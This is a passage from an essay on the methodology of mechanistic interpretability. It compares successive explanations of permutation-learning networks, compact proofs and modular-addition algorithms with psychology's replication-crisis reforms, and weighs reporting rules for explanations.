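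The third account fills these gaps using geometry. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. With four cards instead of five, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle turns or reflects it onto itself. In the simplest case, the network has one neuron for each ordered pair of points, and all the neurons measure the points along the same direction. In terms of cards, they all use the same list of five numbers.

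Let f(j) be the number for position j, and let g be the shuffle that separates a candidate answer from the right one. For five cards, the formula of Wu and colleagues reduces to

$$\text{score} = \text{constant} - \sum_{j=1}^{5} \max\big(0,\; f(g(j)) - f(j)\big)$$

The right answer has no penalty, because g then leaves every card in place. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate that wrongly swaps the first two positions has a penalty of 2, and one that swaps the first and last has a penalty of 8. The matrix algorithm would give both the same score, because each puts three cards in the right place. Unequal penalties may therefore explain some of the 15 per cent of the variation that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained.

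The third account also explains a puzzling result from the first paper, that networks learned the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs only 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test the accounts against one another, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A program receives a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a percentage that the network's accuracy is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, in which case the percentage will usually be low. The program works in four steps:

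1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far the real network's scores could at most depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which this departure is too small to overturn the margin.

Suppose the margin is 2. If the departures could reduce it by at most 1.5 on some pair, the real network must answer that pair correctly. If they could reduce it by 2.5, the pair isn't counted as correct, although the network may well get it right.

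A good explanation makes this faster than trying all 14,400 pairs. In the third account, scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so the program can find the margin from a single pair. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The speedup has little practical use here, but it shows that the explanation has captured some regularity in the weights. It should grow with larger groups, because the work grows with the cube of the group's size for brute force and with the square for the proof.

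Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Using the third account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 per cent across all 100, with most values close to either 100 per cent or zero. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, even when the team trained new ones without the constant that the account had left out. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

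The method handles one researcher degree of freedom well. Part of the search for an explanation was unreliable, so the team ran it several times on each network and kept the version with the best guarantee. Choosing the best of several analyses would inflate the result in most studies, but here every version gives a valid minimum.

A guarantee of zero is much weaker evidence against an account than a high guarantee is for it, because somebody has to turn the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues, who wrote the programs for both their own account and its rival, concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about the coset account. A defender of the coset account could try to write a better program, but would probably have to specify the missing details and might arrive at something close to the third account.

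### The networks it did not explain

The proof failed for about half of the networks. The team inspected those networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their account. In some, the neurons did not share a single list of numbers. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points, and the team could only speculate about how these networks reached the right answers. The remaining 55 networks had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent.

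The account did slightly worse for four cards, where 48 per cent of the networks did not fit it, and much worse for the even shuffles of five cards, where 78 per cent did not. The proofs also gave no useful limit on the loss, so we can learn little from them about how confident a network is in its answers.

All of these networks pass the tests that the first two explanations relied on. Without the failed proofs, Wu and colleagues might have described what they saw in the networks that fit their explanation and assumed it held for the rest.

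### What made correction possible

The first explanation stood for about ten months before the second appeared, and the third followed ten months later. That is fast compared with many disputes in psychology, but rather slow for a network with 128 neurons. Even after the third explanation, nearly half of the five-card networks were not fully explained.

The task was public and all three teams released their code, so the later teams could study the same kind of network. They could also train hundreds of new ones to rule out that the first team had analysed an unusual case. Access to the complete weights let Stander and colleagues find a pattern in individual neurons that the first analysis had missed. The original researchers also helped them. Chughtai discussed the project with them, and Nanda told them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

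The mathematics mattered at least as much, because the teams had a complete list of subgroups and irreducible representations to compare with the neurons, and theorems linking subgroups to representations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that in all these earlier studies the solution was already well known, and researchers were looking for evidence that the network had learned it. Chughtai and colleagues said they knew of no earlier description of their exact algorithm, but they assembled it from standard parts.

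None of this would have exposed the problem without a rival hypothesis. The first paper's measurements had already replicated across groups, designs and seeds, and more replications would have made the matrix multiplication explanation look even better supported. Stander and colleagues made progress by asking what else could produce the same measurements, and Wu and colleagues then asked what else could produce the results of the coset tests.

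Later work has confirmed some of what the teams observed. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and towards the simple relation between input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had measured. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every pair, so it doesn't settle how the ReLU neurons combine. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on the first account to explain how a transformer multiplies numbers modulo n.

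### Clocks, pizzas and approximate cosets

Addition modulo a number has led to a similar dispute. Networks learn to place the numbers around a circle, and researchers have described two ways of adding them. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, like moving a clock hand forward. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points on the circle, and the direction of the average gives half the sum of the angles. When the two points are nearly opposite, their average lies close to the centre and the signal is weak, so the network needs several circles.

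*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objected that the original study of the clock algorithm had left the ReLU neurons unexplained, and that the study of the pizza algorithm had explained them only by listing their output for every input. Such a list is accurate but no shorter than what it describes. According to this paper, the neurons approximate an integral by a sum, and each neuron contributes one term.

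*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In one pizza network that added modulo 59, a neuron that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers four above and four below it. The paper calls these evenly spaced sets approximate cosets. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and the groups together identify the answer.

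If this is right, it slightly weakens the comparison with addition modulo 53. That group has no exact cosets, but its networks may use approximate ones. If they do, the tests by Stander and colleagues may have detected something that the two kinds of network share. The tests still could not establish the exact account. Whether a clock and a pizza count as one algorithm or two also depends on how much detail an explanation has to include, and researchers can't settle that by inspecting the weights.

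### From 128 neurons to a language model

Language models lack most of the conditions that helped here. Almost no one can retrain a large one a hundred times. Testing every possible input is impossible even for short prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten tokens. Most prompts also have no agreed right answer, so a researcher who wanted a guarantee would first have to choose a property to guarantee, such as the model always preferring "Mary" in a certain kind of sentence.

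Compact proofs also get weaker as a network gets deeper. Gross and colleagues developed them on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and the proofs carried over to 151 seeds. The main obstacle they identified was the accumulation of small errors with no structure that an explanation could describe. Suppose an explanation is wrong by at most 0.01 in the first of twelve layers, and each later layer could at worst double the error. The limit after the last layer is

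$$0.01 \times 2^{11} \approx 20$$

which is far more than GPT-2's average lead of 3.56 in the names task. The actual error would probably be much smaller, because errors in different directions tend to cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest replacing strict proofs with estimates of the typical case. These might work for larger models, but they would give up the guarantee that made the comparison between the three accounts so informative.

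Small networks can also be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge for interpretability researchers. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release. The shuffling networks are much larger, but they have many symmetries that mathematicians had already described.

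Known mathematics can sometimes help researchers study a language model too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers know the right answers to these problems and can list other ways of adding. They could therefore write down what each method predicts, and check that their interventions give a different result in a small network trained to use another method. The tests of the coset account lacked this last check.

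## Which of psychology's reforms would have caught these errors

Psychologists responded to their replication crisis with larger samples, corrections for multiple tests, shared data and code, more replication, and pre-registration, which means writing down hypotheses and analyses before seeing the results. They designed most of these reforms to keep chance findings out of the journals. But chance had little to do with the mistakes about shuffling networks, place names and stored facts, so most of the reforms would not have caught them.

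### What the reforms were designed to stop

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. The basic experiment compared two groups of 20 people, using random numbers as measurements, so a single planned test would be significant at the 0.05 threshold 5 per cent of the time. They then allowed the imaginary researcher some common liberties and counted how many of 15,000 simulated samples gave at least one significant result.

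| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten people to each group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Ignore gender, or adjust for it in either of two ways | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The last figure is so high because the choices multiply. Three outcome measures, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions allow 72 analyses of one experiment. If the 72 were independent, at least one would be significant 97.5 per cent of the time. The analyses overlap heavily because they use the same people, so the figure is only 61 per cent.

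Interpretability researchers have at least as much freedom. Miller and colleagues identified six choices in tests of circuits. Even with only two options each, these would give 64 versions of a test, and a researcher could run all of them on a small model in an afternoon.

Simmons and colleagues also used these liberties in a real experiment. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than the others, a significant difference (p = 0.040).

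Simmons and colleagues mostly proposed disclosure. They wanted authors to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, and to collect at least 20 observations per condition unless they had a good reason not to. They also wanted authors to list every variable and condition, and to report what the results would be without any exclusions or adjustments. Reviewers were to make authors show that their results did not depend on arbitrary analysis decisions.

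### Whether the reforms raised replication rates

For a while, psychologists seemed to have direct evidence that the reforms worked. *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported four laboratories' tests of 16 new findings using the best current practices. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the reforms and whose executive director co-wrote the paper, announced that practices such as larger samples and pre-registration were associated with high replicability.

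*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the team had not pre-registered the analyses behind the title's claim, although the paper said it had, and had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Jessica Hullman (2024), who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that she could not make sense of how it established a high replication rate. The "original discoveries" were sometimes effects from pilot studies and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies. The retraction removes what had looked like the most direct test of the reforms, but it does not show that they fail.

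*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the significance test, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated, with no significant trend by publication year. The lack of a trend is weak evidence against the reforms, because many of the papers appeared before pre-registration was common, and Tyner and colleagues did not compare pre-registered studies with unregistered ones.

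More recent psychology papers may replicate more often. Clearer Thinking's *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* describes the first twelve replications by Transparent Replications, a project that repeats randomly chosen new studies from leading psychology journals. Ten mostly or completely succeeded, though with so few studies the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. The project found no clear case of results inflated by flexible analysis. Pre-registration probably deserves little of the credit, since only seven of the studies were pre-registered and five of those departed from their plans without saying so.

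The case for larger samples is stronger because it follows from arithmetic. In the studies that Tyner and colleagues repeated, the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, a researcher needs about 123 people; for 0.10, about 783. Many psychologists can't afford 783 participants, but an interpretability researcher can usually run 783 prompts in minutes. Interpretability researchers can adopt this reform almost for free, as the reassuring view suggests.

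### The cases side by side

In the table, "yes" means that applying the reform to the original experiment would have been enough to expose the mistake. "Mismatch" means that the researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another.

| Claim | Kind of error | Larger samples | Correction for multiple tests | Pre-registration | Shared code | Replication on new data | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
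| A circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2's lead for the right name | Estimation error, from the choice of settings | No | No | Partly | No | No | Running the test with other settings |
| An autoencoder's features are the network's own units | Non-identifiability | Slightly | No | No | No | Yes, with a new seed | Training again from another seed |
| 186 transistors are each specific to one video game | Mismatch | No | No | No | No | Partly, with new games | The chip's known design |
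| A probe's map shows that the trained layers work out locations | Mismatch | No | No | No | Indirectly | No | Random layers, and spelling alone |
| Causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact | Mismatch | No | No | Partly | No | No | Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact |
| Networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | Non-identifiability | No | No | No | Indirectly | No | A rival explanation, then compact proofs |

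Two of the claims need qualifying. Jonas and Kording offered the game-specific transistors as a warning, and nobody believed the transistors were really specific to one game. The controls undermined the claim about the map, which is an interpretation, but part of what Gurnee and Tegmark reported survived.

Correcting for multiple tests would have changed none of these results because the effects were too large or, on the chip, involved no chance. The correction does work on the errors it was made for, such as the ten attention heads that seem to detect sarcasm because someone tested 200.

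Pre-registration would have helped a little with the names circuit by preventing the team from trying many settings and reporting the best score, though I know of no evidence that they did this. But a second team could still have registered different settings and honestly reported a different percentage. The rule for reviewers that Simmons and colleagues proposed would have worked better, because the original team would have had to show how the 87 per cent changed under other reasonable settings.

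In the research on facts, pre-registration would have helped only if the researchers had registered a prediction about individual facts, such as "a fact that traces to layer 6 will be easier to edit at layer 6". Testing ten thousand facts instead of a thousand would have made the average trace more precise, but imprecision in the average did not cause the error.

Whether replication on new data would have caught an error depends on what is new. Many of an autoencoder's features don't recur when another is trained from a new seed, but running the same autoencoder on more text wouldn't reveal this, because its features stay the same. Even new seeds would not have exposed the wrong explanation of the shuffling networks, because the measurements behind it recurred in networks trained from those seeds.

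Researchers found these errors by devising new experiments, not by rerunning shared code exactly. But sharing code made some of those experiments easier. Garg could check that he had reproduced the New York probe before comparing it with spelling, and later teams could train the same kind of shuffling network.

The table probably understates how useful psychology's reforms would be across interpretability as a whole. It covers well-known findings that other researchers thought worth re-examining, so simple sampling errors are likely to be rarer among them than in ordinary papers. Most of the projects that Bai and colleagues checked lacked even a proper measure of uncertainty, and a written plan exposed the acronym score based on only 20 examples. The table shows that interpretive errors can survive the reforms, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the field's errors are interpretive.

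### Registering the claim as well as the analysis

The best argument for pre-registration in interpretability is that, before any result makes one interpretation more attractive than another, researchers have to write down their claim, how they will test it and, in a good plan, which alternatives the test should rule out. This benefit has little to do with chance findings. Suppose a team planning to probe for locations had to state what score it would expect if the model's layers did nothing with location. It would have to consider how much information about location the embeddings and the spelling already contain, which would suggest a control for each.

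Preregistration also makes it harder to enlarge a claim later. If the registered plan is to test whether a probe can decode a city's coordinates, readers can see that the paper's claim about a "world model" goes beyond that plan.

But preregistration doesn't stop researchers from choosing a bad measure. Olah and Jermyn's team could have preregistered its summary statistics for tanh-regularization and correctly predicted that they would improve, but the statistics would still have been misleading.

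The tests of the coset explanation are an even better example. Preregistering Stander and colleagues' predictions would have made their success look more impressive, but the addition networks, which have no coset mechanism, would still have given the same pattern of results. The predictions needed to differ from those of a rival explanation, and preregistration doesn't ensure that.

A plan also can't list alternatives that nobody has thought of. Chughtai and colleagues could not have registered the coset explanation as a rival to matrix multiplication, because nobody had yet proposed it for these networks.

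The defence is right that writing down claims and alternatives is useful, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on a registry. The registration date matters mainly because it stops researchers from changing their plans after seeing the results. It is weaker evidence of this in interpretability than in psychology, because a researcher can run an experiment in a minute and then register the result as a prediction. One way to prevent this is to register predictions about a network that nobody has trained yet.

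A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post argues that pre-registration makes it harder to get strong-looking results from bad science, and so gives researchers less reason to run sloppy studies, though it cannot turn bad science into good. This should also apply to interpretability when a strong result depends on trying many analyses. It would not help with the place-name probe, because that probe scores well on random layers at the first attempt.

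### The same dispute in psychology

Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2022) argues that psychologists' claims are often much broader than their statistics support. Suppose a psychologist shows two sad films to 500 people and concludes that sadness makes people generous. The usual analysis treats the people, but not the films, as a sample from a larger population. With only two films, the psychologist has learned little about sadness in general, however many people watch them. An interpretability researcher makes a similar mistake by running a million prompts on one network to support a claim about all language models.

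Oberauer and Lewandowsky, in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (2019), blame the replication crisis partly on weak theories. If a theory only loosely suggests a hypothesis, testing the hypothesis gives little evidence for or against the theory, however carefully the test is repeated. The claim that a model stores a fact in its middle layers had a similar weakness, because it was unclear whether the claim implied that each fact is best edited at the layer where tracing locates it.

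Feest (2024), in *What is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?*, describes one camp that wants better methods and another that wants better theories. She thinks both have a point, but she sides with those who say that better replicability alone cannot solve the problem of interpretation. Researchers need data that recur and that would have been different if their conclusion had been false.

Feest's example is an experiment on whether smiling makes people happier. Participants held a pencil in their mouths in a way that used their smiling muscles, then rated how funny they found a cartoon. The original result seemed to support the idea, but a later replication did not. Researchers then found that the effect had disappeared because the replication team filmed the participants. Feest concludes that psychologists should study this sensitivity to context rather than treat it only as a nuisance.

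Networks are easier to study in this respect, since recording a network's activations does not change them. But Feest's requirement applies to networks too. The place-name probe on Pythia would have scored only slightly lower if the layers had learned nothing about location in training, so its score was weak evidence that they had learned something.

Clearer Thinking judged that seven of the twelve recent psychology studies it assessed had at least a minor case of "Importance Hacking", its term for presenting a real, replicable finding as more valuable than it is. The most common faults were results that did not generalise and too little attention to plausible alternative explanations. The sample is small and the judgements are the project's own, but the results are roughly what we would expect if psychologists had become better at avoiding chance findings without becoming much better at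 interpreting their results.

Hullman had already compared psychology's problems with those of machine learning in *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022). The paper notes that social psychologists usually want to explain behaviour and often have small samples and noisy measurements, while machine-learning researchers usually want to make predictions and have far more data. Researchers in both fields make undisclosed choices about their data and imply that their findings hold beyond the setting they studied. But critics of data practices in machine learning often focus on systematic error, including measures that don't capture the intended concept.

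Hullman and colleagues also reject the belief that researchers needn't think about how their data arose if a huge dataset gives accurate predictions. They mention the "big data paradox", in which researchers become overconfident as their samples grow. In the earlier calculation with a million prompts on one network, for example, the margin of error was fifty times smaller than the bias.

Their comparison is about predictive models, but interpretability researchers make causal claims, as psychologists do. They also have as much data as other machine-learning researchers, so they could combine the strengths of both fields by running controlled experiments on very large samples. They could also combine the weaknesses, for example by calculating a tiny p-value from a million prompts for a measurement that doesn't test the claim.

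### Rules for reporting an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting rules aimed at interpretation as well as chance. Researchers should:

- state which behaviour and inputs they want to explain, which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error;
- report how much error remains in the best explanation;
- work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if it doesn't, report all those that fit;
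- show how much the result varies with the seed, data, interventions and choices of analysis;
- compare the result with suitable controls, such as random networks or shuffled labels;
- say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

These rules would have caught more of the errors in the table than psychology's usual reforms. Varying the settings would have shown that the 87 per cent was unstable, and varying the seed would have shown the same of the autoencoder features. A control would have shown how much of the place-name score was due to the trained layers. Researchers tracing facts would have had to separate a causal claim about activations from a claim about storage in the weights.

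The rule to report every explanation that fits is the hardest to follow. For the network with two components that each copy the input, we could start by giving each of the four possible circuits a probability of 25 per cent. The usual test rules out the empty circuit and leaves {A}, {B} and {A, B} at 33 per cent each, and repeating it changes nothing. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out {B}, leaving two circuits at 50 per cent each. Forcing B to 1 in the same way rules out {A}, leaving {A, B} at 100 per cent. A paper that reported all three circuits at 33 per cent after the usual test would not mislead readers into thinking that {A} was the answer.

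This works because we can list all four circuits. An explanation missing from the list gets no probability, however well it fits the data. If the list for the shuffling networks had contained only matrix multiplication and a few poor alternatives, the probability of matrix multiplication would have risen towards 100 per cent.

The rules would add little work to most studies. Researchers can resample activations they have already saved, and some controls take a single run of the model or less. But the rules do not stop researchers from choosing questions or kinds of explanation that favour their preferred answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and asks only that they report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

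The paper therefore fits neither view of the replication crisis neatly. Like the worried view, it holds that better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves solve non-identifiability. Yet it recommends that interpretability researchers use more statistics, including pre-registration and ways of combining results across studies. It also values full access highly, as the reassuring view does.

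The paper argues that many of the field's improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to researchers who would say the field needs better methods, not more statistics. I think whether researchers use these checks routinely matters more than whether they are called methods or statistics. The paper also disagrees with Olah and Jermyn less than it first appears to, because it exempts exploratory work, and they recommend direct observation partly because so much of interpretability is still exploratory.

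### Rivals, known answers and independent teams

Naming a rival explanation takes almost no effort, and it helps most when the rival predicts a different result. For the shuffling networks, a useful test would have been a case where the matrix multiplication and coset explanations predicted different outputs. Researchers who can't think of such a test learn that their evidence doesn't yet favour either explanation. They may also miss a rival explanation entirely, but another team with different training may think of it.

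Researchers can expose a bad method by testing it on systems with known answers, even when nobody has a rival explanation. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show that an autoencoder could reconstruct activations fairly well while finding less than a tenth of the true features. The addition networks similarly exposed the flaw in the coset tests. Success on such a system is less informative than failure, because a language model may lack the property that made the method work there. For some claims, such as where a large model stores a fact, researchers are only starting to build suitable test systems.

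Another reform is to give several teams the same data and question. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did this in neuroscience, the teams reached different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the study as part of that field's reckoning with its methods. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a larger exercise, in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed each of 100 published studies. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses came within a twentieth of a standard deviation of the original result, but 74 per cent reached the original conclusion. Another 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect.

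Having several teams independently analyze the same network would be easy with an open-weight model, since every team could download it. This would probably have shown that the names circuit's score depended on the settings, because different researchers make different choices. It would have helped less with the map of places if every team had trained a linear probe and compared it with random guessing, since they would all have reported high scores and might all have credited the trained layers.

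Teams are more likely to expose an interpretive error if they can choose their own methods and have to explain their results as well as report a number. They could then exchange explanations and try to design an experiment that would refute the other teams' explanations. Three teams did something like this with the shuffling networks, but they worked one after another, and it took twenty months.
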